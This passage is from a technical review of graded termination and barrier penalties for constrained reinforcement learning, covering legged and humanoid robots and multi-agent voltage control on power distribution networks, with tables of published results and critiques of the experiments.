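| Graded termination | 683 | 0.5% |

Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that hard termination failed because an untrained robot always violates at least one constraint. Every reward is then multiplied by zero, so all attempts earn the same and there are no differences in reward for PPO to learn from. The failure penalty caused the same problem for the car that always drove too fast. The problem arises easily when there are many limits. If an untrained robot broke each of 60 limits on 5% of steps, independently of the others, fewer than 5% of its steps would be free of violations.

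The hopper and the humanoid learned well with hard termination, but they only had to avoid falling, and they started each episode on their feet. The Solo-12 test also left out the recurrent network that Sun and colleagues had added to cope with short episodes. Hard termination failed with standard PPO on this task, but it might still work with a different learner.

The second row shows that grading alone wasn't enough. With a ceiling of 1, a violation at a quarter of the recent maximum leaves 75% of the reward. But δ depends only on the worst of more than 60 violations, and early in training one of them is probably close to its maximum, so δ is close to 1 most of the time.

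The full method therefore uses two kinds of ceiling on the termination probability. Collisions of the knees or body with the ground, and foot impacts above 50 newtons, have a ceiling of 1 throughout training because they could break the robot. All other limits, including those on torque, joint speed and acceleration, start with a ceiling of 0.05 that rises to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore at first and has to be more careful later. For a collision, which either happens or doesn't, a ceiling of 1 is practically hard termination, but a foot impact slightly above 50 newtons still carries only a small termination probability.

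The comparison with N-P3O is less certain. Chane-Sane and colleagues wrote their own version of it, grouped similar limits together, and turned two limits on foot movement into rewards because N-P3O had trouble converging otherwise. The two methods therefore didn't solve exactly the same problem, and the table shows violations only for torque.

### On the real robot

For rough terrain, the policy also received a height map of its surroundings. Chane-Sane and colleagues then ran it on the real Solo-12 without further training, using motion capture cameras to track the robot's position on a known course. Each version made 40 attempts at each obstacle.

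| Version | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | High platform | Average torque violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed as a reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 0.5% |
| Speed as a limit | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 1.7% |
| Speed as a reward, style limits always on | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 3.7% |

The style limits make the robot walk naturally, for example by keeping its body level. Chane-Sane and colleagues normally switch them off on rough ground. When the limits were left on, the average success rate fell from 79% to 34%, since a robot can't climb a platform as high as its body without tilting. The robot also violated its torque limit more often. A graded penalty doesn't help much if the limit itself conflicts with the task.

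In the second row, the commanded speed was a constraint instead of a reward, so the robot lost future reward when it strayed too far from that speed. This robot climbed the stairs sideways twice as often as the one with a speed reward, which often didn't attempt the climb. The robot with the speed constraint also exceeded its torque limit about three times as often. Chane-Sane and colleagues think it explored unsafe movements more readily to reach the right speed. The maximum in the formula may also have contributed, because while the robot is far from its commanded speed, a smaller torque violation doesn't increase δ.

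### From height maps to a camera

Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) followed up with *SoloParkour*, which taught the same robot to climb, jump and crawl using only an onboard depth camera and its internal sensors. Simulating camera images is slow, so they first trained a policy that received the shape of the terrain directly. They then used its experience to help train a second policy that took the camera images as input.

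The second policy learned from stored experience, so a termination probability δ computed earlier may be wrong when it is reused, because the running maximum has changed. The program therefore stores the size of each violation and recomputes δ whenever it uses that experience again. It also takes the square root of each violation to reduce the influence of extreme values. A violation at a quarter of the running maximum then counts as half of it.

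In successful simulated runs, the robot exceeded the torque limits on less than 4% of steps at most difficulty levels. When Chane-Sane and colleagues removed the limits from the second stage, the robot got further on the obstacle courses but exceeded them far more often, although it had learned from the same careful examples. They judged those policies unsuitable for the real robot.

With the limits in place, the real robot climbed a 40 cm step, one and a half times its own height, in 85% of attempts. It jumped a 35 cm gap in 70% and crawled under a 20 cm obstacle every time. It kept within its motor limits, but there was no limit on battery current. The robot probably drew more current than its batteries could supply, and the experiments may have damaged them.

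### When losing the reward is a relief

All of this assumes that the agent has something to lose. Robot rewards usually contain negative terms for jerky movement or high power use, and these can make the total negative. Suppose a robot loses 0.3 per step while it keeps its limits. If it breaks one, it loses 0.6 per step, but with a constant termination probability of 0.25:

keeping the limit: −0.3 × 100 = −30

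breaking the limit: −0.6 × 2.9 = −1.7

The factors 100 and 2.9 come from the earlier table. The violation doubles the loss on each step, but it improves the return because it soon reduces the weight of all later losses to almost zero. The always-on fear penalty backfired in a similar way.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues analyse a subtler form of the problem, in which the factor 1 − δ shrinks penalties as well as rewards. A power penalty of 1 counts in full while the robot stays within its limits, but a penalty of 1.2 counts as only 0.9 if a violation raises δ to 0.25. Joints use more power when they move fast and push hard, which is also when they tend to exceed their speed and torque limits, so the power penalty tends to be scaled down when power use is high.

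To fix this, they write every term as a positive reward for good behaviour. Instead of subtracting the legs' power use P, they add a reward proportional to exp(−P/450), with P in watts. This factor is 1 when the legs use no power, 0.37 at 450 watts and 0.14 at 900. Multiplying a positive reward by 1 − δ can only reduce it, so the robot never gains by violating a constraint to escape a penalty.

Individual terms can be negative as long as the total reward never is, because termination can then only lower the return of any given sequence of movements. Chane-Sane and colleagues assumed non-negative rewards from the start, and noted that this loses no generality as long as the reward has a lower bound. In the example, adding 1 to the reward at every step gives a return of 70 for keeping the limit and 1.2 for breaking it. *SoloParkour* adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step, then raises any negative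 total to zero. This is simple, but the agent can't tell which steps with a negative total are worse. Positive terms that decrease smoothly, like the power reward, avoid this problem.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues applied their rule to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, which had to walk over rough ground in lunar gravity and bring its gripper to a target. Falls, hard foot impacts and contact with anything but the feet had a ceiling of 1, and the other limits had ceilings that rose from 0.05 to 0.25. On easy terrain the gripper ended up 3.2 cm from its target on average. They compared the robot with one trained without the softer limits, in 5,000 simulated episodes of 10 seconds on easy rough ground:

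| Limit | Time in violation, all limits | Time in violation, softer limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.9% |
| Joint speed | 0% | 4.9% |
| Distance of leg joints from their normal position | 6.5% | 38.6% |
| Foot slipping | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Body speed | 11.6% | 22.7% |

The robot with all limits never fell, hit the ground too hard or touched anything with the wrong part of its body. The limits were also fairly independent. When Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues removed only the limit on joint positions, the robot exceeded that limit 52.9% of the time, up from 6.5%, while violations of the other limits changed little.

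The results don't show how much the positive rewards contributed, because all the robots used them. Testing the remedy would require training a robot with the same limits and ordinary negative penalties.

The violations of the body-speed limit are easier to explain. The limit was 0.25 metres per second, so the robot could walk at most 2.5 metres in a 10-second episode without exceeding it, and some targets were that far away. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues conclude that a robot that never broke the limit would miss the most distant targets. Because the termination probability was at most 0.25, the robot could speed up when reaching the target was worth the lost reward.

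## A humanoid robot: penalties that start before the limit

The termination probability for the four-legged robot stayed at zero until the robot broke a limit, so moving a joint at 99% of its permitted speed was penalized no more than keeping it at rest. In their method, DeCap (Decoupled Constraint-aware Policy), Panchal and colleagues start raising the probability at 70% of each limit. They train a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to walk smoothly, because jerky motion wears out the hardware and shakes the robot's cameras and anything it carries.

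### Separate limits for arms and legs

Designers usually encourage smooth motion by subtracting a penalty for sudden changes from the reward. The robot can then accept jerky motion whenever this improves its walking enough. DeCap has no such term in its reward and instead limits four quantities at each joint:

| Quantity | Limit for the arms | Limit for the legs and waist |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate (how fast the commanded joint positions change) | 5 rad/s | 20 rad/s |
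| Acceleration | 20 rad/s² | 600 rad/s² |
| Torque | 4 Nm | 20 Nm |
| Speed | 1.5 rad/s | 10 rad/s |

The legs have to react quickly to absorb shocks from uneven ground, while the arms need to move very little. Panchal and colleagues chose the limits by measuring the joint movements of an ordinary walking policy. They set the leg limits near the range that this policy used and the arm limits towards the lower end of its range.

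### Losing reward from 70% of the limit

Between 70% and 100% of a limit, the termination probability follows the bounded barrier described earlier, with an exponent κ of 2. A joint at 85% of its limit is halfway through this margin, so u = 0.5 and the barrier equals 0.75.

The program multiplies this number by a maximum p, which is 0.5 for the arms and 0.25 for the legs and waist. The full rule for the termination probability δ is:

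- below 70% of the limit, δ = 0
- from 70% to the limit, δ = p·[1 − (1 − u)²]
- past the limit, δ = p + (1 − p)·(violation ÷ largest recent violation), up to at most 1

As with the four-legged robot, only the highest probability across all the limits counts at each step. The table shows the probability for a single joint, and the return of a robot that receives a reward of 1 per step and holds the joint at that level. The discount factor is 0.99, so the return without a penalty is 100.

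| Share of the limit | Probability, arms | Return, arms | Probability, legs | Return, legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 71% | 0.03 | 24 | 0.02 | 38 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 6.2 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 85% | 0.375 | 2.6 | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 3.9 |

For sustained motion, the point where the penalty starts is practically the limit, because holding an arm joint at 71% already removes three quarters of the return. Short peaks reduce the return less. A single step at 85% removes 37.5% of all later reward, and one at 100% removes half.

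Past the limit, the probability reaches 1 when a violation is as large as the recent maximum. The four-legged robot earned no reward under a similar rule, but the humanoid learned to walk, possibly because its limits were easier to keep. A policy trained with only a simple penalty on the action rate exceeded the acceleration and action-rate limits on 5–8% of steps.

### A curve that flattens towards the limit

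With any exponent above 1, the bounded barrier rises fastest at the onset and flattens towards the limit, the reverse of a logarithmic barrier. This shape suits a robot that already moves gently, because small differences around 70% change its return a great deal. It helps less when a robot's joints often peak at 90% or more. Lowering a peak from 97% to 95% barely improves the return, and the peak has to fall much further before the improvement is noticeable. Random variation during training can produce these larger reductions if it is wide enough to take the joint out of the flat part of the curve.

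Past the limit, δ rises again in proportion to the violation. Early in training, though, this slope may be shallow because the largest recent violation is big. If the recent maximum is 3 rad/s over the arm's speed limit, a joint that is 0.3 rad/s over has a probability δ of 0.55, compared with 0.50 at the limit.

An exponent of 1 would make the barrier a straight line, and an exponent below 1 would make it steepen towards the limit. Panchal and colleagues report results only for exponents of 2, 3 and 6, so their experiments don't show whether the flattening helps or whether another bounded curve would work better.

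### How much the early start contributed

Panchal and colleagues trained each policy three times in simulation. They compared DeCap with several other methods, including:

- **Smoothness rewards:** ordinary penalties on changes in the action and on changes in its rate of change.
- **CaT:** the graded termination that Chane-Sane and colleagues had developed for the four-legged robot.
- **N-IPO:** their own version of training with a logarithmic barrier.
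- **DeCap without the barrier:** the same separate limits, but no penalty below 100%.

| Method | Action rate, arms | Acceleration, arms | Action rate, legs | Acceleration, legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness rewards | 1.72 | 7.32 | 5.92 | 16.8 |
| CaT | 1.63 | 7.19 | 6.70 | 25.8 |
| N-IPO | 1.57 | 7.87 | 9.06 | 35.4 |
| DeCap without the barrier | 0.83 | 4.00 | 5.99 | 17.1 |
| DeCap | 0.65 | 3.80 | 5.02 | 14.1 |

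Most of the improvement in the arms was achieved without the barrier. Their action rate fell from 1.63 with CaT to 0.83 without the barrier and 0.65 with it, so the barrier contributed less than a fifth of the total reduction. The standard deviations of the last two figures are 0.33 and 0.26, both larger than the 0.18 difference between them. With three training runs, that difference could be due to chance.

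The barrier had a clearer effect on other measures. It cut the legs' acceleration from 17.1 (standard deviation 0.03) to 14.1 (standard deviation 0.40) and halved the arms' average joint speed from 0.32 to 0.16. The legs' action rate fell from 5.99 to 5.02, but it varied widely without the barrier, with a standard deviation of 0.98.

Switching off the barrier changes how abruptly the penalty starts as well as where it starts. Without the barrier, an arm joint's termination probability jumps from 0 to 0.5 at the limit, whereas CaT's probability starts from zero there and grows with the violation. The test therefore compares a gradual increase that starts before the limit with a sudden jump at the limit, so some of the barrier's benefit may come from removing the jump. A third version, with a gradual increase that starts at the limit, would separate the two effects.

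The comparison with CaT has a similar weakness. Panchal and colleagues applied the leg limits to the whole body when they trained with CaT, so the robot's arms could accelerate at up to 600 rad/s² instead of 20. Tighter arm limits alone would probably have made the arms move more smoothly. The result supports giving arms and legs different limits, but it is weak evidence that DeCap's termination formula is better than CaT's.

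### Choosing the onset

Panchal and colleagues also varied the penalty's onset and exponent. In this table, violations are the share of steps on which at least one arm joint exceeded its limit, and the return counts only the reward for walking at the commanded speed.

| Onset | Exponent | Acceleration violations | Action-rate violations | Speed error (m/s) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.50% | 4.02% | 0.40 | 27.5 |
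| 70% | 2 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.30 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.16% | 0.18% | 0.30 | 37.2 |
| 70% | 3 | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.35 | 35.0 |
| 70% | 6 | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.38 | 34.5 |

Starting the penalties at 90% of the limit instead of 70% produced slightly more violations but a 6% higher return. In a run of 1,000 steps, the arms exceeded their action-rate limit on about 1.8 steps instead of 1.2. Which onset is better depends on how much damage a brief violation does. The robot with an onset of 90% also compared well with the one trained with smoothness rewards, which had about the same rate of arm violations and a return of 36.0.

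An onset of 50% made training collapse, with 35 times as many acceleration violations as an onset of 70%. Panchal and colleagues attribute this to the termination probability rising too early. An arm joint at 60% of its limit already has a termination probability of 0.18, and one at 70% has 0.32. Since they had based the limits on the range of ordinary walking, much of the robot's normal movement probably lay in this zone. A single joint there is enough to remove most of the later reward, so the robot gains little by keeping its other joints within their limits.

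Starting the penalty at 50% of the limit seems to harm learning by penalising movements that the robot needs for walking. An exponent of 6 makes the curve rise so fast that an arm joint at 75% of its limit has a termination probability of 0.33, close to the 0.375 that it has with an onset of 50% and an exponent of 2. Yet the robot with an exponent of 6 learned well and hardly ever broke a limit. The two settings differ most between 50% and 70% of the limit, where only the 50% onset penalises the robot.

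Higher exponents made the robot follow its commanded speed less accurately. Panchal and colleagues attribute this to the curve becoming nearly flat over most of the margin, so that the penalty is almost the same for a joint well inside the margin as for one at the limit. But a higher exponent also increases the penalty everywhere between onset and limit. Averaged over the margin, an arm joint's probability is 0.33 with an exponent of 2, 0.375 with 3 and 0.43 with 6. The heavier penalty may have made the robot move more cautiously, which would also explain why it broke fewer limits.

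A designer can use measurements of the robot's motion to choose the penalty's onset as well as the limit. The onset should be above the levels the task regularly requires, and far enough below the limit that random variation rarely takes a joint from the onset to the limit. If no such point exists, the limit is probably too tight for the task.

### Results on the real robot

Panchal and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real G1 without further training and averaged three runs for each method. Compared with smoothness rewards, DeCap reduced the arms' action rate from 0.25 to 0.10 and their acceleration from 3.82 to 1.75. The legs' action rate hardly changed (1.04 against 1.03), but the legs used 27% less energy.

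Motion sensors on the head, torso and wrist recorded how much the robot shook on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes in both directions. The wrist's angular velocity was 18–33% lower with DeCap than with smoothness rewards. The reduction was smaller for the head on rough ground. On gravel, the head's angular velocity was 0.56 rad/s with DeCap and 0.61 rad/s with smoothness rewards (standard deviations 0.30 and 0.39), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

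The robot trained with DeCap completed every run unaided with a 1.2 kg weight attached to its right hand. During the comparison runs, an operator had to step in to keep the robot stable. Neither method had included such a weight in training.

Panchal and colleagues ran only the full method in these hardware tests, never DeCap without the barrier, so the tests can't show whether the early onset matters on the real robot or whether the separate limits would have been enough. They name DeCap's main weaknesses as its sensitivity to the exponent and the need to choose limits by hand, and they expect that other hardware may need new settings.

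### A logarithmic barrier with a moving limit

A logarithmic barrier is undefined beyond the limit, where most untrained robots start. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) solved this by moving the limits during training. They used three reward terms and eleven limits to train six kinds of four-legged robot and the two-legged Atlas. The robots weighed from 11 to 135 kg.

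Their barrier acts on the expected total cost of violations, as a cost budget does. The program maximises

J + Σ log(dₖ − Jₖ)/t

where J is the expected return, Jₖ the expected cost for limit k, and dₖ the permitted cost. The setting t controls the steepness. For joint positions, speeds and torques, the cost is the share of joints outside their permitted range, which must average no more than 2.5%. A joint at 99% of its speed limit costs nothing. The barrier is thus graded in how often violations happen, but each step still gives a hard signal, whereas DeCap grades every step by nearness.

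Before each update, the program replaces the permitted cost with a temporary one:

temporary limit = max(dₖ, Jₖ + α·dₖ)

Suppose the permitted rate is 2.5% and an untrained robot's joints are out of range 40% of the time. With α at 0.02, the temporary limit is 40.05%. The robot's rate is just below that, so the logarithm is defined and its slope is steep. If the next update brings the rate down to 38%, the limit moves to 38.05%. The limit keeps falling with the rate until it reaches 2.5%, and then stays there.

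While a cost is above its real limit, the gap inside the logarithm is α·dₖ, so the barrier pushes the cost down with a weight of 1/(t·α·dₖ). Raising either t or α tenfold makes this push ten times weaker. Kim and colleagues tried each change and got nearly the same result. Unwanted body motion, which had a limit of 0.35, ended at 0.44 with the larger α and 0.45 with the larger t, compared with 0.32 in the standard setting. Reducing t tenfold kept every cost well below its limit but earned less reward. Reducing α tenfold made the first updates very small, because the optimiser rejected any step that crossed the temporary limit. The same settings, t = 100 and α = 0.02, worked for all seven robots.

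The barrier's push weakens once a robot is well inside the real limit, but it doesn't vanish. At half the permitted cost, it is 25 times weaker than at the edge of a temporary limit. Kim and colleagues compared the barrier with a version of Zhang and colleagues' linear penalty, which stops acting as soon as a limit is met. The joints were out of range 2.5% of the time with the linear penalty, exactly the permitted rate, and 1.5% of the time with the barrier. The robot also walked slightly better with the barrier, earning a reward of −0.242 against −0.271. Kim and colleagues explain that the penalty inside the limit keeps improving useful behaviour, for example by reducing foot slip that is already within its limit.

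Violations also stayed well under 2.5% outdoors. In about 25 minutes of data from Raibo, a real four-legged robot, joint positions were out of range 0.7% of the time, speeds 0.1% and torques 0.2%.

N-IPO, the logarithmic barrier in Panchal and colleagues' tests, performed much worse than this record would suggest, exceeding the humanoid's leg acceleration limit on 3.2% of steps. But N-IPO was their own reproduction, and they trained it with PPO. Kim and colleagues had used TRPO instead because they found training with PPO less stable. The comparison therefore doesn't show that logarithmic barriers are unsuitable for humanoids.

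### A barrier that continues past the limit

Another group at the same institute, KAIST in South Korea, kept the limits fixed. In *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*, Kim, Lee and Park (2024) used a relaxed barrier, which follows the logarithm well inside the limit and switches to a quadratic curve shortly before it. The quadratic continues past the limit, so the barrier is finite everywhere.

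If z is the distance left before the limit and δ is the distance at which the curve switches, the reward term is

log z for z > δ, and log δ − ½·[((z − 2δ)/δ)² − 1] for z ≤ δ

Here δ is a distance, not a probability. The two curves have the same slope, 1/δ, where they meet. The slope doubles by the time the joint reaches the limit and keeps growing beyond it. For joint speeds, the limits were 8 rad/s in either direction and δ was 2. The barrier has one term for each direction, and their sum falls by 0.83 as the speed rises from 0 to 6 rad/s, by 1.37 from 6 to 8, and by 2.38 from 8 to 10. A robot that starts far outside its limits therefore gets the strongest signal to return, whereas DeCap's curve would level off just before the limit.

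Such steep penalties can outweigh the other rewards or give the policy an incentive to end the episode. Kim, Lee and Park trained separate critics for the barrier and the ordinary reward, and rescaled both signals before combining them. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* used the same relaxed barrier and separate value estimates for a one-legged robot that performs flips.

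In simulation, halving or doubling δ did not noticeably affect how well the four-legged robot followed its commanded speed. More extreme values changed its style, and an overly strict limit on foot clearance made it lift its feet too high. The group wanted to guide the robot's style rather than ensure strict compliance, so these results don't show how reliably a relaxed barrier enforces a safety limit.

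### What a barrier can guarantee

In control theory, the word "barrier" also refers to a condition that an action must satisfy before the machine carries it out. Let h be a number that is negative in safe states and zero at the limit. A controller keeps the machine safe if every action satisfies

h(next state) ≤ (1 − η)·h(current state)

with η between 0 and 1. For a car with a limit of 100 km/h, h can be its speed minus 100. At 95 km/h, h is −5, and with η = 0.2 it may rise to at most −4, so the car may reach 96 on the next step. From there it may reach 96.8. Each step can use up only a fifth of the remaining distance, so the car never exceeds 100. A safety filter like the drone's can enforce this condition.

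A barrier penalty gives no such guarantee. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) describe safety from barrier terms in a reward as soft, meaning that violations can still happen, particularly early in training or when conditions differ from those in training. Badly chosen weights can also fail to prevent violations or make the agent too cautious. DeCap uses termination instead of a reward term, but with its best-known setting the arms still exceeded their acceleration limit on about one step in 1,000.

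On simple tasks such as pole balancing, Kushwaha and Biron report violation rates at or near zero for filters and 1–10% for shaped rewards. They cite only two papers for the shaped-reward range, one of which uses a different kind of function, and the studies they reviewed differ in tasks and measurements. They offer the comparison as guidance, not a ranking.

A filter's guarantee fails if its model of the machine is wrong. Near a limit, there may be no action that satisfies every condition, and the filter then has to relax one. Kushwaha and Biron recommend combining a soft penalty during training with a hard filter when the machine is in use. They also find that scaling these methods to machines with many moving parts remains a major obstacle, so their advice is harder to follow for a humanoid than for a drone or a pole on a cart.

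## Voltage control on a power network: three shapes of penalty compared

The robots' limits applied to their own joints, but on a power network dozens of controllers share one set of limits that none of them can meet alone. Rooftop solar panels make the task harder. At midday they can feed more power into a neighbourhood than it uses, which raises the local voltage, and in the evening heavy use lowers it. Network operators usually allow a deviation of 5%, so every voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value.

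*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces a simulation of this problem and uses it to compare three graded penalties. An inverter connects each solar installation to the network. Besides delivering solar power, the inverter can supply or absorb reactive power, which does no useful work but shifts the voltage. Each inverter is a separate agent. Every three minutes, it receives the voltages, loads and solar output in its region and chooses how much reactive power to supply or absorb. All agents receive the same reward.

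### Voltage against losses

Reactive power increases power loss, because the extra current heats the lines. Suppose a single line has resistance r and reactance x and carries a net active power P and a net reactive power Q. In the approximations that Wang and colleagues use, the voltage change along the line is proportional to r·P + x·Q, and the power loss is proportional to r·(P² + Q²). The voltage change is zero when Q = −(r/x)·P, but the loss is smallest when Q = 0.

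If r is twice x, cancelling the whole voltage change multiplies the loss by five, while cancelling half of it only doubles the loss. A good controller therefore corrects the voltage only enough to bring it back into the permitted range.

The benchmark has one measure for each side of this trade-off. Power loss is the network's total loss, averaged over time steps. The controllable rate is the share of time steps on which every bus (a point where lines, loads or panels connect) has a voltage within the range. A single bus outside the range is enough to exclude a step, so on the largest network, one group of trained agents had a controllable rate of only 78% even though 2.3% of voltages were out of range on average.

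The reward combines the two aims:

reward = −(average of l(v) over all buses) − 0.1·(average reactive power per inverter)

Here l(v) is the penalty for a bus at voltage v. Reactive power replaces the power loss because it is easier to compute, and it counts as positive whether an inverter supplies or absorbs it.

### The three formulas

The L1 penalty is the distance from the nominal voltage, l(v) = |v − 1|. The L2 penalty is the square of that distance, l(v) = (v − 1)². Both penalize any deviation from the nominal voltage, however small.

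Wang and colleagues proposed the bowl-shaped penalty to combine the advantages of the other two:

- outside the permitted range, l(v) = 2·|v − 1| − 0.095
- inside it, l(v) = 0.04 − 0.01·N(v)

N is the bell curve of a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Turned upside down, it forms the rounded bottom of the bowl, and the straight lines form its sides. At the limit, the penalty rises only from 0.0048 to 0.0050, but its slope jumps from 0.18 to 2.

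| Penalty | Value at 1.04 | Slope at 1.04 | Value at 1.07 | Slope at 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.040 | 1 | 0.070 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.0016 | 0.08 | 0.0049 | 0.14 |
| Bowl | 0.0032 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 2 |

With L1, moving a bus from 1.04 to 1.00 improves the reward twice as much as moving it from 1.07 to 1.05, although the first move is unnecessary and only the second ends a violation. With the bowl, the second move improves the reward about 13 times as much as the first. With L2, it improves the reward 1.5 times as much, but both improvements are tiny.

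To compare these slopes with the weight of 0.1 on reactive power, we need to know how strongly reactive power affects the voltage. Suppose all buses have the same voltage, which is too high, and each extra unit of reactive power lowers it by k. Further correction improves the reward as long as the slope multiplied by k is more than 0.1. The table shows the voltage at which the agents would stop correcting it.

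| Voltage change per unit, k | L1 | L2 | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.026 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.025 | 1.013 |

L1 has the same slope everywhere, so if any correction is worthwhile, the agents correct all the way to the nominal voltage. This wastes reactive power on voltages that were already acceptable. L2's slope shrinks as the voltage approaches 1, which avoids some of the waste, but when k is 0.5 the agents leave the voltage at 1.10, far outside the range. With the bowl, the agents stop exactly at the limit for any k between 0.05 and 0.57, because the penalty's slope jumps there. With a larger k, even the bowl makes them correct more than necessary.

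### Results on three networks

Wang and colleagues tested the penalties on networks with 33, 141 and 322 buses, which had 6, 22 and 38 agents respectively. They trained seven algorithms with each penalty on each network, using five random seeds, for a total of 315 runs. The simulations used three years of electricity consumption from Portugal and solar output from a Belgian network operator, and each training episode simulated half a day.

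They judged L1 the best choice for the smallest network, the bowl for the middle one and L2 for the largest, based on the median performance of the seven algorithms during training. The final tests, each on ten randomly chosen episodes, give a similar picture:

| Network | Penalty | Median controllable rate | Median power loss (MW) | Highest controllable rate of any algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
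| 33 buses | L1 | 90.3% | 0.071 | 97.0% |
| 33 buses | Bowl | 85.4% | 0.077 | 96.5% |
| 33 buses | L2 | 75.0% | 0.071 | 85.8% |
| 141 buses | L1 | 77.3% | 1.525 | 96.0% |
| 141 buses | Bowl | 75.0% | 1.450 | 92.1% |
| 141 buses | L2 | 67.1% | 1.350 | 72.9% |
| 322 buses | L1 | 40.0% | 0.102 | 77.7% |
| 322 buses | Bowl | 43.2% | 0.098 | 68.1% |
| 322 buses | L2 | 51.1% | 0.081 | 71.1% |

On the middle network, the bowl's median power loss was 5% lower than L1's, but its controllable rate was also 2.3 percentage points lower. Which penalty is better depends on the operator's priorities, and an operator who cares mainly about voltage would choose L1.

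The last column leads to a different conclusion from the medians. If the designer can pick the algorithm as well as the penalty, L1 has the highest controllable rate on all three networks. On 322 buses, the best algorithm was MADDPG, which trains agents with a critic that has access to all agents' observations and actions. MADDPG reached 77.7% with L1 and 67.3% with L2, although its power loss was lower with L2 (0.053 MW against 0.070 MW).

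L2 has a higher median on this network largely because of a weaker algorithm, IDDPG, in which each agent learns independently. IDDPG's controllable rate rose from 36.7% with L1 to 65.9% with L2. Two multi-agent versions of PPO stayed between 39% and 45% with every penalty. With only ten test episodes per algorithm, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

No penalty made the learned controllers as reliable as droop control. Under this simple rule, each inverter absorbs more reactive power the further its own voltage rises, and supplies more the further it falls. Droop control had a controllable rate of 100% on the two smaller networks and 99.4% on the largest. It has an advantage because it can react much faster than once every three minutes. Many of the learned controllers had lower power losses, but they broke the voltage limits more often.

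### Why L2 did better on the largest network

Wang and colleagues suggest that L2's gentler slope makes it easier for many agents to adapt to one another. This is plausible because agents that all react strongly to the same voltage could overcorrect together. L2's median controllable rate was 15 points below L1's with 6 agents, 10 points below with 22 and 11 points above with 38, which fits the explanation. But Wang and colleagues didn't test the explanation separately, for example by changing the number of agents on one network.

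The networks also differ in the size of their inverters. Peak solar output averages about 1.5 MW per inverter on the smallest network, 3.6 MW on the middle one and 0.1 MW on the largest, most of which operates at low voltage. The reward penalizes reactive power in absolute units, so inverters on the largest network lose little reward by using their full capacity. In the simplified example, this corresponds to a large k, where L2 brings the voltage into the range and wastes the least reactive power.

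On the other two networks, k is smaller, and some results suggest that L2 may give the agents too little reason to act. On the 141-bus network, IDDPG trained with L2 had a controllable rate of 49.3% and a power loss of 0.966 MW, compared with 37.9% and 0.956 MW without control, so these agents had little effect.

This explanation is also untested, and it accounts for the power losses better than for the controllable rates. An agent that overcorrects wastes energy, but that alone shouldn't push voltages out of the range.

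A fair comparison of shapes would also have to match their sizes. At the voltage limit, the L1 penalty is 0.05, about ten times the bowl penalty and twenty times the L2 penalty. Switching from L1 to L2 therefore changes the penalty's shape and also makes voltage matter much less relative to reactive power. The algorithms normalise the total reward during training, but this doesn't change the relative weight of its two terms. Wang and colleagues would have needed to train each shape with several different weights to separate the effects.

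### A failure penalty for overloading the network

The benchmark combines its graded penalty with a failure penalty. If the agents' actions overload the network, the simulation goes back to the previous state, ends the episode and replaces the usual reward with −200.

All the other rewards are negative or zero, so without this penalty the agents could gain by crashing the network early, as the robots with negative rewards could gain by breaking a limit. If every bus stays at the edge of the permitted range, the L1 penalty adds up to at most 5 with the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used. The crash penalty of −200 is 40 times as large, which is enough to outweigh the usual penalties. The agents still need the graded term to learn to control the voltage, because a failure penalty for overloads gives no information about ordinary voltage violations.

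### Later results on the benchmark

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Voltage in Power Distribution Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Transformer*, kept the penalty of −200 and the three graded penalties but gave the agents a different neural network, which accounts for how the buses are connected and learns to predict how many voltages are out of range. They trained with all three graded penalties on power networks of 141 and 322 buses, and report that the choice of penalty mattered less with better neural networks.

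Their detailed test results cover only L2. Averaged over 120 test days, MADDPG's controllable rate on 141 buses rose from 73.8% to 98.9% with the new network, even though L2 had been the worst penalty there in 2021. On 322 buses, it rose from 86.1% to 92.4%.

In *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) added information about recent actions and the season. They report that L1 performed best in most of their experiments, which contradicts the idea that each size of network needs its own shape. They plot the training results separately for different penalties, but they chose the best penalty for each method in the final tests, so readers can't tell from the test figures how much the penalty contributed.

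The two studies do allow a rough comparison, because both used the same 120 test days and tested plain MADDPG:

| Network | MADDPG with L2 (2022) | MADDPG with its best penalty (2024) | Best result in the 2024 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 buses | 73.8% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| 322 buses | 86.1% | 86.0% | 95.3% |

On the 141-bus network, a better choice of penalty could apparently have produced most of the improvement that the 2022 study achieved with a new neural network. On the 322-bus network, the choice of penalty seems to have made no difference to plain MADDPG, and the improvement came from the new method. The two studies may also have differed in other details of training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

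Both studies also reduced the weight on reactive power from 0.1 to 0.01 on the 141-bus network. Plain MADDPG's controllable rate with L2 was still only 73.8%, slightly above the 68.9% in the 2021 tests. It used more than twice as much reactive power as the agents with the new neural network, but used it ineffectively. The balance between the two terms of the reward therefore does not fully explain L2's poor results.

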